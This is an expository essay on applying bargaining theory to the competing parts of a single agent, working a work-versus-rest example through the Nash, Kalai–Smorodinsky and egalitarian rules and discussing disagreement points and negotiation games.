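# Bargaining between the parts of one agent: choosing the bargaining rule and the disagreement point

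## An agent whose parts bargain with each other

Some theories of agency treat a single agent as a coalition of parts with different goals, and its behaviour as the settlement those parts would reach by bargaining. A familiar example is a person with a free day and an unfinished job, where one part wants to work and another wants to rest. People in this position often say they made a deal with themselves to work until four and then stop. It is less clear what this deal amounts to, since only one person was involved, nobody made or rejected an offer, and the person would have done something that day even without a deal.

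Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory about parties who can all gain from an agreement but differ about which one to make. It can give "the deal between them" a precise meaning if someone specifies a rule for picking one of the settlements that would benefit both sides, and what each side gets if they never settle. In a house sale, the outcome without a deal is obvious, since the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. But describing a person as made up of parts specifies neither the rule nor what each part gets without a deal.

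### What each part gets from a day

A *part*, or sub-agent, is a component of one agent that has its own preferences over what the whole agent does. A part need not be conscious, clever, or located in a specific place in the brain, but its preferences must be fairly orderly. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which founded the field, assumes that each bargainer can consistently rank any two prospects, including gambles between prospects. Given a few conditions of this sort, a *utility function* can represent the preferences. It assigns higher numbers to better prospects, and it values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its possible results.

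Suppose that the person can spend each day in one of three ways, with these utilities for the two parts:

| How the person spends the day | Work part | Rest part |
|---|---|---|
| Work all day | 10 | 0 |
| Rest all day | 0 | 6 |
| Work with breaks | 8 | 3 |

The numbers are invented, but each has a definite meaning. The 8 means that the work part is indifferent between a day of work with breaks and a gamble with an 80% chance of a full day of work and a 20% chance of a full day of rest. The rest part's 3 is halfway between 0 and 6, so it is indifferent between the same day with breaks and a gamble with equal chances of a full day of work and a full day of rest.

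The numbers mean no more than that because, as Nash noted, if a function *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, and multiplying the rest part's column by ten would leave the table describing the same two parts. So the table does not show that the work part gets more out of a day with breaks than the rest part does, and adding the columns is not meaningful. The totals are now 10, 6 and 11, which puts work with breaks first. After the multiplication they are 10, 60 and 38, which puts resting all day first, though neither part's preferences have changed. A method for settling between parts must therefore either avoid comparing one part's gains with the other's or get a common scale from something other than their preferences.

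### The options open to the whole agent

The *feasible set* contains every combination of utilities that the parts could get from something the whole agent can do, including random mixtures of options. If we write utilities as (work part, rest part), the three pure options are (10, 0), (0, 6) and (8, 3), and the feasible set is the triangle with those corners. The person can reach (5, 3), for example, by tossing a coin each morning between all work and all rest. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema and agree to toss for it. Each of them values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, so the toss is worth halfway between the two outings to each.

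Alternating between days has the same effect as flipping a coin if each part cares only about the average day. This extra assumption matters, because a rest part that needs some rest *every* day would hardly accept three days off at the end of a long stretch instead.

The *Pareto frontier* consists of the feasible points at which no part can gain without another part losing. The coin toss is not on it. Working with breaks every day gives (8, 3), which is better for the work part and no worse for the rest part. Alternatively, five days with breaks and three days of rest in every eight give (5, 4.125), and now the whole improvement goes to the rest part. The frontier runs in two straight stretches:

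- From (0, 6) to (8, 3) the person mixes rest days with break days. Each rest day that becomes a break day gives the work part 8 and costs the rest part 3.
- From (8, 3) to (10, 0) the person mixes break days with full working days. Each switch still costs the rest part 3, but the work part now gains only 2.

Two parts that bargain competently should end up somewhere on this line, because at any other point at least one of them could do better without making the other worse off. But the line runs from resting every day to working every day, so this is a weak prediction.

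To get a single answer, bargaining theory adds a *disagreement point*, which is the utility each part gets if the parts reach no agreement, and a *bargaining rule*, which is a function from a feasible set and a disagreement point to one agreed outcome. The usual term for a bargaining rule in the literature is "bargaining solution", and there are several competing ones. The Nash rule maximises the product of the parts' gains over the disagreement point, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives every part the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and the egalitarian rule gives all parts equal gains on a common scale.

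The disagreement point matters even before anyone picks a bargaining rule, because it limits which outcomes both parts will accept. If the person dithers when the parts fail to agree, neither working nor resting, the day is worth 0 to both parts, and every point on the frontier is at least as good for each of them. If they toss the coin instead, which is worth 5 to the work part and 3 to the rest part, each part will refuse anything less, and only the stretch of the frontier from (5, 4.125) to (8, 3) remains. Working with breaks every day is better for both parts than dithering, but compared with the coin toss, all of the gain goes to the work part.

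### Where the idea comes from

The modern picture of a mind as a crowd of smaller agents comes from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky's agents compete more than they negotiate. His principle of non-compromise, which MIT's *Glossary of Terms* reproduces from the book, holds that the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes among its own competitors, until others take control. If work and rest conflict for long enough, for example, hunger may take over and the person goes to eat. The principle describes what happens when parts fail to agree, but not the terms on which they might agree.

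Philosophers came to bargaining through moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, observed that one cannot simply apply expected utility theory to this uncertainty, because many moral theories deny that one should always maximise expected utility. He proposed an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for support. He left the form of the bargaining open. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced the parliament with an explicit bargaining problem. The moral theories are the players, the agent's degrees of belief in them are the *bargaining weights* (numbers that give a part more or less influence), and a weighted form of the Nash rule picks the outcome. They tentatively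 concluded that this approach is inferior to at least one version of the standard view, which ranks acts by their expected moral value, but they did not think the matter clear-cut.

Garrabrant (2022) placed Nash bargaining in a wider family of techniques that he calls geometric rationality, which tend to maximise the expected logarithm of a quantity. Nash bargaining fits because the outcome that maximises a product of gains also maximises the sum of their logarithms. *Unpacking geometric rationality* points out that multiplying the parties' utilities as they stand assumes that each party's alternative to a deal is worth zero. Nash also put the no-deal outcome at zero, but he started from a known event, the absence of cooperation, and then chose utility functions that gave it that value. Without such an event, the zero point of each utility scale is arbitrary.

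The proposal that bears most directly on the work-and-rest case is *Coalitional agency*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024). It treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests with some awareness of their situation. They bargain with one another and with a higher-level goal of making the agent's goals more systematic. Ngo's examples include a person who respects the wishes of their younger selves and a country that balances the rights of its member states against central power. He describes the proposal as speculative and vague, and says it is unclear what would make agreements between parts binding without outside enforcement. His tentative answer is that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep its present ones.

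Ngo leaves open which bargain such parts would strike. He asks whether coalitional agency can be understood as an approximation to some known bargaining solution, for instance where agreements are hard to specify or enforce. He mentions CoCo values, ROSE values and negotiable reinforcement learning, which are more recent proposals than the three classic rules. In 2025 he added that parts which cannot foresee every decision would do better to bargain over procedures for deciding than over outcomes, and he argued that a weighted sum of their utilities is too inflexible a form for the coalition to take. He thought that idealised solutions, including Nash's, should still apply in principle, but he knew of little work on this. He does not choose a rule, and no rule gives an answer without a disagreement point.

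Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalized a narrower version in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. Each part is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to it. The composite agent multiplies the parts' distributions together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to one. A part gains from membership if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own. They prove that two parts that differ can sometimes both gain when there are three or more possible outcomes, but never when there are only two.

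Two examples illustrate how much the parts must agree for both to gain from pooling. Suppose both parts give a day with breaks a probability of 0.9, while the work part gives full work 0.07 and full rest 0.03, and the rest part does the reverse. Pooling with equal weights then benefits both very slightly. If both give the day with breaks only 0.6, and the work part gives full work 0.35 and full rest 0.05 while the rest part does the reverse, both lose.

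The mathematics is clean partly because two awkward choices, the bargaining rule and the disagreement point, are built into the definitions. The pooling formula is fixed in advance, and each part compares membership with a world in which outcomes follow its own distribution. That comparison is sensible for separate agents who might or might not merge. But the work part and the rest part of one person share a single day, so they cannot both have that alternative.

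### One body and no way out

Nash illustrates an ordinary bargain with two people, Bill and Jack, who trade goods without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. With the utilities Nash assigns to these objects, under his rule Bill gives Jack everything except the box and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. If they fail to agree, each keeps what he started with. Nash's model assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

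The parts of a person don't meet that condition, because they own nothing separately, they act through one body, and whatever that body does with the next hour affects them both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same observation about moral theories: there is conflict inside the agent, but "only the agent as a whole can act." This also makes it hard to fill in the table of utilities from observation. We can learn what Bill likes by watching what he chooses when he is alone, but the work part never chooses alone. We have to infer its preferences from what the whole person does or reports, but the bargain was supposed to explain what the whole person does.

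A part also cannot leave the agent. Kıbrıs points out that in the standard model an agreement needs everybody's consent, but any one party can bring about disagreement by refusing. If Jack refuses, he can look for somebody else to trade with. If a rest part refuses the work part's terms, it remains in the same body, and the disagreement point has to represent what that body does in the meantime. The standard model also requires the disagreement point to be in the feasible set, so for parts it should correspond to something the agent can actually do. In the example, (0, 0) lies outside the triangle and becomes feasible only if a day of dithering joins the list of options. Adding that option does not change the frontier.

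A theory of bargaining between traders can formally be applied to the parts of a single agent. Two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point count as the same problem and receive the same answer, however different they are physically. Kıbrıs reports that critics have objected to this feature of the theory, and the objection is more pressing when the bargainers are parts of one agent. A bargaining rule takes no other input, so if sharing a body affects the settlement, it can do so only through the feasible set or the disagreement point.

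### How parts settle and how they should

The question "What is the deal between the parts?" can be descriptive, about how they do settle, or normative, about how they should. Kıbrıs draws the same distinction for bargaining rules in general. On the descriptive reading, which he attributes to Nash, a rule is a prediction of the outcome the bargainers will reach, and is judged by how well it fits real negotiations. On the normative reading, a rule is a way to choose a good compromise, as an arbitrator would.

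As a description of people, the theory starts with a handicap. Nash assumed bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed of each other's tastes, and an urge to lie down is not obviously any of these. There is also the possibility that no bargaining takes place. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, remarks that some people seem to run something like an internal dictatorship, with many of their motivations suppressed, whereas he tries for cooperative relations among his own. This is one researcher's impression and he offers no data for it. Still, if he is right, a bargaining theory describes some people and not others. (He also thinks that a good mathematical account of agents composed of agents does not yet exist, which is a fair warning about everything in this area.)

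The normative reading doesn't require the parts to negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that theories bargain only metaphorically, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They aim to choose whichever disagreement point yields a satisfactory theory of what to do.

If someone works every day without a break, at (10, 0), a theory that predicts (8, 3) for them is wrong as a description. The mismatch does not count against it as a recommendation, and the theory may even give the person a reason to change. The meaning of the disagreement point also depends on whether the theory is descriptive or normative. In a descriptive theory, it is what this person does when they cannot make up their mind, which one could in principle observe. In a normative theory, it is a baseline for what counts as a gain, which somebody has to defend by argument and which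 may never occur. Ngo hopes to formalise the coalitional picture well enough to make predictions, but he also says that keeping the bargains among one's parts seems to have normative force, as something that an ideal agent would do. A rule that predicts people's behaviour well might be a bad recommendation, since the parts of actual people may settle on terms that nobody would recommend.

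## How the three bargaining rules pick an outcome

The rules are easiest to compare on one case with everything else fixed. In this case, the person dithers whenever the two parts fail to agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each part's gain equals its utility. If *w* is the work part's utility and *r* is the rest part's, the frontier is the line *r* = 6 − 3*w*/8 between resting every day and taking breaks every day, and the line *r* = 15 − 3*w*/2 between taking breaks every day and working straight through every day.

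The three rules choose three different points, all on the first of these lines:

| Rule | Work part | Rest part | Full rest days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 8 | 3 | 0% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.15 | 3.69 | 23% |
| Egalitarian | 4.36 | 4.36 | 45% |

On all the other days the person works with breaks.

### The largest product of gains

The Nash rule looks at the outcomes that leave neither part below its disagreement utility, and picks the one that maximises

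(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u* is a part's utility from the agreement and *d* is its utility from disagreement. Here that is just *w* × *r*. On the first line the product is *w*(6 − 3*w*/8), which rises until *w* reaches 8. On the second it is *w*(15 − 3*w*/2), which would peak at *w* = 5 and so falls all the way from 8 to 10. The maximum is therefore 24, at (8, 3), and the person never takes a full day off.

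On a graph, the points with a given product of gains form a hyperbola, and larger products give hyperbolas further from the disagreement point. The Nash outcome is the point where the furthest hyperbola that reaches the feasible set touches it. In the example, this point is only just at the corner, because the hyperbola's slope there is −3/8, the same as the slope of the first line. If a full day of rest were worth 6.5 to the rest part instead of 6, the outcome would move from the corner to about (7.43, 3.25), with full rest on 7% of days.

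Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, which the literature calls axioms, and derived the product from them. In their now usual form there are four:

- Efficiency: the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two parts leaves the problem unchanged, they get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or the unit of one part's utility changes the numbers but not what the agent does.
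- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: suppose the rule picks some outcome from a large feasible set, and then options disappear while the disagreement point stays put. If that outcome is still available, the rule still picks it.

Independence is the axiom that needs defending. Nash argued that if two rational people would settle on an outcome given every option in the large set, they should also be willing to rule out the options outside a smaller set that contains that outcome. Agreeing to this commits them to less than the full bargain does, and it leaves them bargaining over the smaller set.

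Only the Nash rule meets all four conditions, and the example can illustrate the proof. Scale invariance lets us divide the work part's numbers by 8 and the rest part's by 3. Working with breaks is then worth (1, 1), working all day (1.25, 0) and resting all day (0, 2), so no option has a total above 2. Suppose we add an imaginary marathon day of work worth (2, 0), or 16 to the work part on the original scale. The feasible set becomes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Because the triangle is symmetric, efficiency and symmetry together require the rule to choose (1, 1). That outcome is still available when we remove the marathon day, so independence requires the rule to keep it. On the original scale it is (8, 3), which is working with breaks.

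The same argument works for any two-part problem. We can rescale so that the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). If some feasible point had a total above 2, a small step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1, which contradicts 1 being the largest product. So the whole feasible set fits inside a symmetric one in which (1, 1) is the efficient and equal choice.

*Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) recounts Alvin Roth's 1977 proof that the Nash rule still follows if the efficiency axiom is replaced by the requirement that every party strictly gains from the agreement. If the requirement is only that nobody loses, the axioms also allow only one other rule, which always returns the disagreement point.

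### The same fraction of the largest possible gain

Look again at the step where the marathon day disappears. The work part has lost the best day it could have hoped for, yet its share of the bargain doesn't move. Whether that day was really irrelevant is, as Kıbrıs reports, a matter of controversy, and the controversy produced the main rival to Nash's rule. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leaves exactly one rule for two parties. (Howard Raiffa had proposed the rule itself in 1953.)

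Their rule uses each part's *aspiration*, the most it could get without pushing the other part below its disagreement utility. It picks the highest feasible point at which

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*a*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*a*₂ − *d*₂),

where *a* is a part's aspiration. In the example the aspirations are 10 and 6. To find the outcome, draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the point (10, 6), which no single day can provide, and stop where it leaves the feasible set. The line is *r* = 0.6*w*. Setting this equal to 6 − 3*w*/8 gives *w* = 6/0.975, or about 6.15, and *r* is then about 3.69. Each part gets 8/13 of its aspiration, or roughly 62%. Since a day with breaks gives the work part 8, it takes 10 such days in every 13 to average 6.15, which leaves 3 in 13 for full rest.

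With the marathon day on the list, the work part's aspiration would be 16. The line would then run to (16, 6) and leave the feasible set at (8, 3). Removing the marathon day moves the outcome from (8, 3) to (6.15, 3.69), although nobody was going to choose that day. So the rule violates independence, as its inventors intended.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with *individual monotonicity*: if new options become available and the other part's aspiration stays the same, a part must not end up worse off. The Nash rule violates this condition. Suppose the person has never thought of taking breaks and knows only three kinds of day: all work, all rest, and a half-day of each, worth (5, 4.5). The Nash rule picks the half-day every time. Then the person discovers that they can work with breaks, at (8, 3). The largest product is now at (7, 3.5), a mixture of one half-day to every two days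 with breaks. The discovery lowers the rest part's payoff from 4.5 to 3.5, even though it removes no options and leaves the aspirations at 10 and 6. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same discovery moves the outcome from (6, 3.6) to about (6.36, 3.82), so both parts gain.

Unlike Nash's, the uniqueness proof starts with a small feasible set and then enlarges it. Dividing each part's utility by its aspiration makes the aspirations (1, 1) and the rule's choice in the work-and-rest example (0.62, 0.62). The small set contains only dithering, all work, all rest, this point, and mixtures of them. It is symmetric, so any efficient and symmetric rule must pick (0.62, 0.62). Restoring the other options doesn't change either aspiration, so neither part may lose. The point is also on the frontier of the full set, so neither part can gain without the other losing, and the choice must remain (0.62,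 0.62).

### Equal gains on a common scale

The egalitarian rule picks the highest feasible point at which *u*₁ − *d*₁ = *u*₂ − *d*₂. On the graph, this is the last feasible point on the line that rises to the right at 45 degrees from the disagreement point. In the example, this means setting *r* = *w* in *r* = 6 − 3*w*/8, which gives *w* = 6/1.375, or about 4.36, so the person rests completely on 5 days in 11.

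The egalitarian rule's outcome depends on the units used for each part's utilities, unlike those of the other two rules. If we again multiply the rest part's column by ten, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still recommend the same days, but the egalitarian rule now equalises gains at 9.375. The person takes no full rest days, works straight through on 69% of days and takes breaks on the remaining 31%. The egalitarian rule therefore has no definite answer until someone supplies a common scale. Adding a constant to one part's utilities, including its disagreement utility, still makes no difference, a property called *translation invariance*.

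In return, the egalitarian rule satisfies *strong monotonicity*, which the other two rules do not. This condition requires that no part loses when the feasible set grows, however the parts' aspirations change. When the marathon day is added, the rest part loses 0.69 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule because the work part's aspiration rises, while the egalitarian outcome stays at (4.36, 4.36).

Kalai showed in 1977 that the egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, translation invariance and a weak form of efficiency. Kıbrıs's proof for two parties starts with a square that has (0, 0) and the egalitarian rule's chosen point, (4.36, 4.36), as opposite corners. In that square, symmetry and weak efficiency pick the top right corner. The actual feasible set contains the square, so by strong monotonicity both parts must get at least 4.36, and no other point on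 this frontier gives them both that much.

Weak efficiency rules out only outcomes that could be improved for *every* part at once. The difference matters when one part can gain no more. Suppose that no day is worth more than 2 to the rest part and that one kind of day is worth (10, 2). If the agent can waste utility, the egalitarian rule picks (2, 2), although the work part could have 8 more units without taking anything from the rest part. This can't happen on the frontier of the main example, because any gain for one part there means a loss for the other.

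For two parts, the rules compare as follows:

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | yes | weak form only |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | no | yes |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity | no | no | yes |

The egalitarian rule satisfies independence because removing options can't raise the highest equal gain, so if the old outcome is still available, it still gives the highest equal gain. The rule satisfies most of the axioms that the other two rules satisfy, but not scale invariance. Whether any of these axioms is reasonable for parts of one agent, rather than for two people, is a separate question.

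### Unequal parts and marginal weights

Symmetry is hard to accept when one part matters more than the other. Dropping it while keeping Nash's other axioms leads to the *weighted Nash rule*, which maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂.

The exponents *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the bargaining weights, and they add up to 1. Equal weights give back the ordinary rule.

Suppose that the person has only two options, working all day or resting all day, and that the disagreement point gives each part the worse of its two utilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the weighted Nash outcome is then the random-dictator point, which is the parts' expected utilities if one part, drawn by lot in proportion to its weight, decides alone. A weight of 0.7 for the work part therefore means that the person works on 70% of days.

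Adding a good compromise makes the outcome much less sensitive to the weights. If *p* is the work part's weight in the full example, the outcome is (16*p*, 6 − 6*p*) for *p* below 0.5, stays at (8, 3) from 0.5 to 0.8, and is (10*p*, 15 − 15*p*) above 0.8. So lowering the work part's weight from 0.5 to 0.4 adds full rest on 20% of days, while raising it to 0.8 changes nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a symmetric version with pure options worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), where the outcome is the compromise for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

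The rule also has a close relation to the weighted sum of utilities. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising its logarithm, which is

*p*₁ log(*u*₁ − *d*₁) + *p*₂ log(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

If each part's utility changes by a small amount Δ*u*, this expression changes by approximately

*p*₁/(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × Δ*u*₁ + *p*₂/(*u*₂ − *d*₂) × Δ*u*₂.

At the chosen outcome, no feasible small change can make that total positive. Because the feasible set includes random mixtures, a small step towards any feasible outcome is itself feasible. The chosen outcome therefore also maximises a weighted sum of utilities over the whole feasible set, where each part's utility has the *local weight* *p*ᵢ/(*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ), evaluated at the chosen outcome.

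At (8, 3) with equal bargaining weights, the local weights are 0.5/8 and 0.5/3. A unit of utility for the rest part counts 8/3 times as much as a unit for the work part, because the rest part has gained less. A part that had gained almost nothing would have a very large local weight, so the rule never leaves a part with positive weight at its disagreement utility when every part could gain from some agreement.

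The local weights describe the choice after it is made but can't be used to make it, because they depend on the outcome and so shift whenever the options or the disagreement point do. Even with the right weights fixed, the weighted sum can leave a tie. Here working with breaks and resting all day both score 1, and only the product separates them. Moving a tenth of the days to full rest gives (7.2, 3.3), which lowers the product from 24 to 23.76. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, make the corresponding point about groups, that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule amounts to choosing what a single expected-utility preference ranks highest.

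The local weights also connect Nash's rule with two older ideas about fairness. *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley, 1967) distinguishes comparisons of utility that aim at the largest total from those that aim at an equitable split. On most scales, these two aims lead to different outcomes. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) presents a theorem that, where both parties can gain, there is always a way to rescale their utilities so that one outcome meets both aims, and that this outcome is Nash's. In the example, multiplying the rest part's utilities by 8/3 turns working with breaks into (8, 8), so the gains are equal, and no option has a total above 16. An egalitarian using this scale would agree with Nash, but the scale is derived from the bargaining problem itself and doesn't show which part feels more strongly.

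The Nash rule responds to the parties' attitudes to risk. In an example that Narahari takes from the economist Roger Myerson, two players divide 30 million rupees and get nothing if they fail to agree. One values money in proportion to the amount, and the other values it at the square root of the amount, which makes her averse to risk. The Nash rule gives the cautious player 10 million and the other 20 million. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the cautious player slightly more, about 11.5 million. Kıbrıs notes that under both rules a party does better when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Similarly, a part of an agent that would accept a poor but certain outcome to avoid a gamble will tend to get such an outcome.

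### Three or more parts

The Nash rule extends to any number of parts by multiplying all their gains together, and the egalitarian rule by equalising all their gains. The axioms that single out each of these rules for two parts still do so for more. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is harder to extend beyond two parts.

Suppose the person also has a part that wants company, and it gets 5 from either a full day in a busy office or a full day of rest with friends. Writing utilities as (work, rest, company), the options are (10, 0, 5), (0, 6, 5) and dithering alone at (0, 0, 0), which is again the disagreement point. The aspirations are 10, 6 and 5. Alternating between the office and the friends gives the work and rest parts half of their aspirations, and no division of time gives both more than half. The company part still gets its full 5. To make all three fractions equal, the person would have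 to waste half of the available company and end up at (5, 3, 2.5), even though (5, 3, 5) is available and leaves no part worse off.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is not efficient for every problem with many parties. One repair is to let the company part keep what is left over, but *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* (Roth, 1979) shows that any rule that is efficient for all these problems must give up at least one of the other properties that single out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when there are two parties.

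The problem with two kinds of day shows why. An efficient rule must give the company part its full 5 there, since every efficient mixture does. A third kind of day, spent alone on a hobby that fully satisfies the work and rest parts, would add the payoffs (10, 6, 0). As fractions of the aspirations, the three kinds of day are then (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). This problem is symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give every part two thirds of its aspiration. The company part falls from 5 to 3.33, which monotonicity forbids because the person has only gained options and no aspiration has changed. Applying the Kalai–Smorodinsky idea to an agent with several parts therefore means accepting some waste or giving up one of the axioms used to justify it.

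With more parts, how one counts them can also affect the outcome. If the rest part were really two parts with identical preferences, the unweighted Nash rule would maximise *w* × *r* × *r*. The outcome in the main example would move from (8, 3) to (5.33, 4), with full rest on a third of all days. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian outcomes would not change, because a duplicate adds no new equality condition. The weighted Nash rule also keeps its outcome if the two copies split the original weight between them, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, because multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents.

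### Negotiations that lead to these outcomes

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived his solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation as a game in which each player does what is best for itself. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, surveys the research that followed.

In Nash's demand game, both parties simultaneously name the utility they want. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, they get the disagreement point. The game alone barely narrows down the outcome, because every point on the frontier is an equilibrium. For example, if the rest part demands 4.36, the work part can do no better than to demand 4.36 too. Nash addressed this by making the parties slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Demanding more then increases a party's gain if the deal goes through, but makes the deal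 more likely to collapse.

At the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, (6.15, 3.69), raising the work part's utility by 1% would lower the rest part's by only about 0.6%. When both face the same small risk of collapse, the work part therefore has more reason to push for a gain than the rest part has to resist. These incentives balance only where a small percentage gain for one part means the same percentage loss for the other, which is the condition for the largest product of their utilities. At (8, 3), raising the rest part's utility by 1% would lower the work part's by 1%, while raising the work part's by a further 1% would lower the rest part's by 4%. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches Nash's outcome.

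Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game of alternating offers is more like ordinary haggling. One party proposes an agreement, and the other accepts it or makes a counterproposal in the next round. This can go on forever, but delay makes any agreement worth less. Suppose each round of delay reduces both parts' utility by 10%. Each part then offers the other just enough that waiting would gain it nothing. If the work part moves first, it proposes (8.03, 2.96). The rest part accepts at once because its own proposal next round would give it 3.29, which is worth 2.96 after the 10% loss. If the rest part moves first, it proposes (7.22, 3.29), and the work part accepts for the same reason.

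Both proposals have the same product, about 23.8 with a 10% loss per round. Each party gets 90% as much when responding as when proposing, so swapping the roles multiplies one gain by 0.9 and divides the other by 0.9. The two products are likewise equal for any other loss per round. As the loss shrinks, the advantage of moving first disappears and the two proposals converge on the point with the largest product. With a 1% loss, they are (8.00, 3.00) and (7.92, 3.03). Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved the general result in 1986.

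When three or more players can each veto a proposal, many different agreements can be equilibria of Rubinstein's game, because players can sustain them with elaborate schemes of reward and punishment. Serrano describes a version that he and Vijay Krishna published in 1996, in which a player who likes its share can sign a side-deal with the proposer and leave the bargaining. This version has a unique outcome, which again approaches Nash's, but it lets players leave, which the parts of one agent cannot do.

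These derivations are weaker support for the Nash rule because another plausible negotiation, devised by Hervé Moulin in 1984, leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Both players name a number between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder makes a proposal. If the other player rejects it, that player gets to dictate the outcome with a probability equal to the winning bid, and otherwise both get the disagreement point. In the example, both bid 8/13. If the work part makes the proposal, the rest part can reject it for an 8/13 chance of dictating and getting 6. That chance is worth 3.69, so the work part offers 3.69 and keeps 6.15. Aspirations matter in this game because either player might get to dictate, whereas in the games that lead to Nash's outcome, the serious proposals all lie close to the final agreement.

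*Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) collects more recent results in which the outcome depends on specific features of the negotiation. One model of alternating offers leads to Nash's outcome when disagreement costs are small and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome when they are high. In a learning model by Hwang and colleagues (2018), the egalitarian outcome becomes the long-run norm if people's deviations from it depend on their latest payoff. An earlier model without that dependence leads to Nash's outcome. Other procedures produce the weighted Nash outcome, including some in which a player's chance of making the next proposal depends on who rejected the last one.

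A game that leads to a given rule is too easy to find. Serrano mentions a trivial one that works for every rule. If all the players name the outcome the rule prescribes, they get it, and otherwise something bad happens to all of them. He is therefore reluctant to call such games foundations, and thinks the axioms deserve the name more. The egalitarian rule has an extra difficulty, because a procedure that equalises gains must change whenever somebody rescales a utility function, even though the players and their options stay the same.

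A bargaining game is informative if its details resemble a real process, but these games assume a lot about the players. Rubinstein's players take turns, look arbitrarily far ahead, dislike delay, and know how much the other side dislikes it. They ignore threats that the other side would not carry out. In the demand game, the players must be unable to back down when their demands are incompatible, since otherwise they would try again. Nash acknowledged that the players need "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments."

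## Which rule suits the parts of a single agent

Since one can easily devise a negotiation that leads to almost any rule, the case for one rule over another has to rest mainly on the axioms. Efficiency is hard to object to when the parts share a single day, and bargaining weights can replace symmetry when one part matters more. The disputes are about scale invariance, monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* notes that no rule can satisfy both monotonicity and independence along with the other standard conditions, which include scale invariance. The egalitarian rule satisfies both by giving up scale invariance, which is reasonable only if the parts' utilities have a common scale.

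### A common scale for work and rest

Suppose we double the rest part's utilities, so that a full day of rest is worth 12 to it and a day with breaks is worth 6. The recommendations of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't change. Under the egalitarian rule, full rest falls from 45% of days to 14%, because the rest part now needs fewer rest days to gain as much as the work part.

If the numbers only represent preferences, as in Nash's model, then neither part has changed and the person has no reason to rest less. If they measure how much each part cares, the rest part now cares twice as much but gets less than a third as many full rest days. An egalitarian can defend this because the aim is equal gains, and a part that gains more from each day off needs fewer days to gain the same amount. But this defence works only if it is meaningful to say that a part cares twice as much as before.

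For these two parts, all three rules equalise gains on some scale. Equal gains give the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome if we multiply the rest part's numbers by 5/3, and the Nash outcome if we multiply them by 8/3. So choosing a rule here amounts to choosing an exchange rate between the parts. The options and the disagreement point determine the rate under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, but for the egalitarian rule we have to get it from somewhere else. Garrabrant (2022) looks for such a rate between people in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* and reports finding none.

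Feeling good and getting what one wants are different things, so the parts of one person may not be easier to compare than two people, even though the same person experiences both the working days and the lazy ones and can say which felt better. In a reply to Garrabrant, Anthony DiGiovanni notes that if somebody kicks a puppy without his knowledge, this thwarts his goals but arguably doesn't affect his welfare. Similarly, a work part that wants a book finished may not care how the person feels afterwards. Caspar Oesterheld adds that utility functions have a fairly solid foundation as representations of preferences, and that he knows of no comparable foundation for a numerical scale of pleasure.

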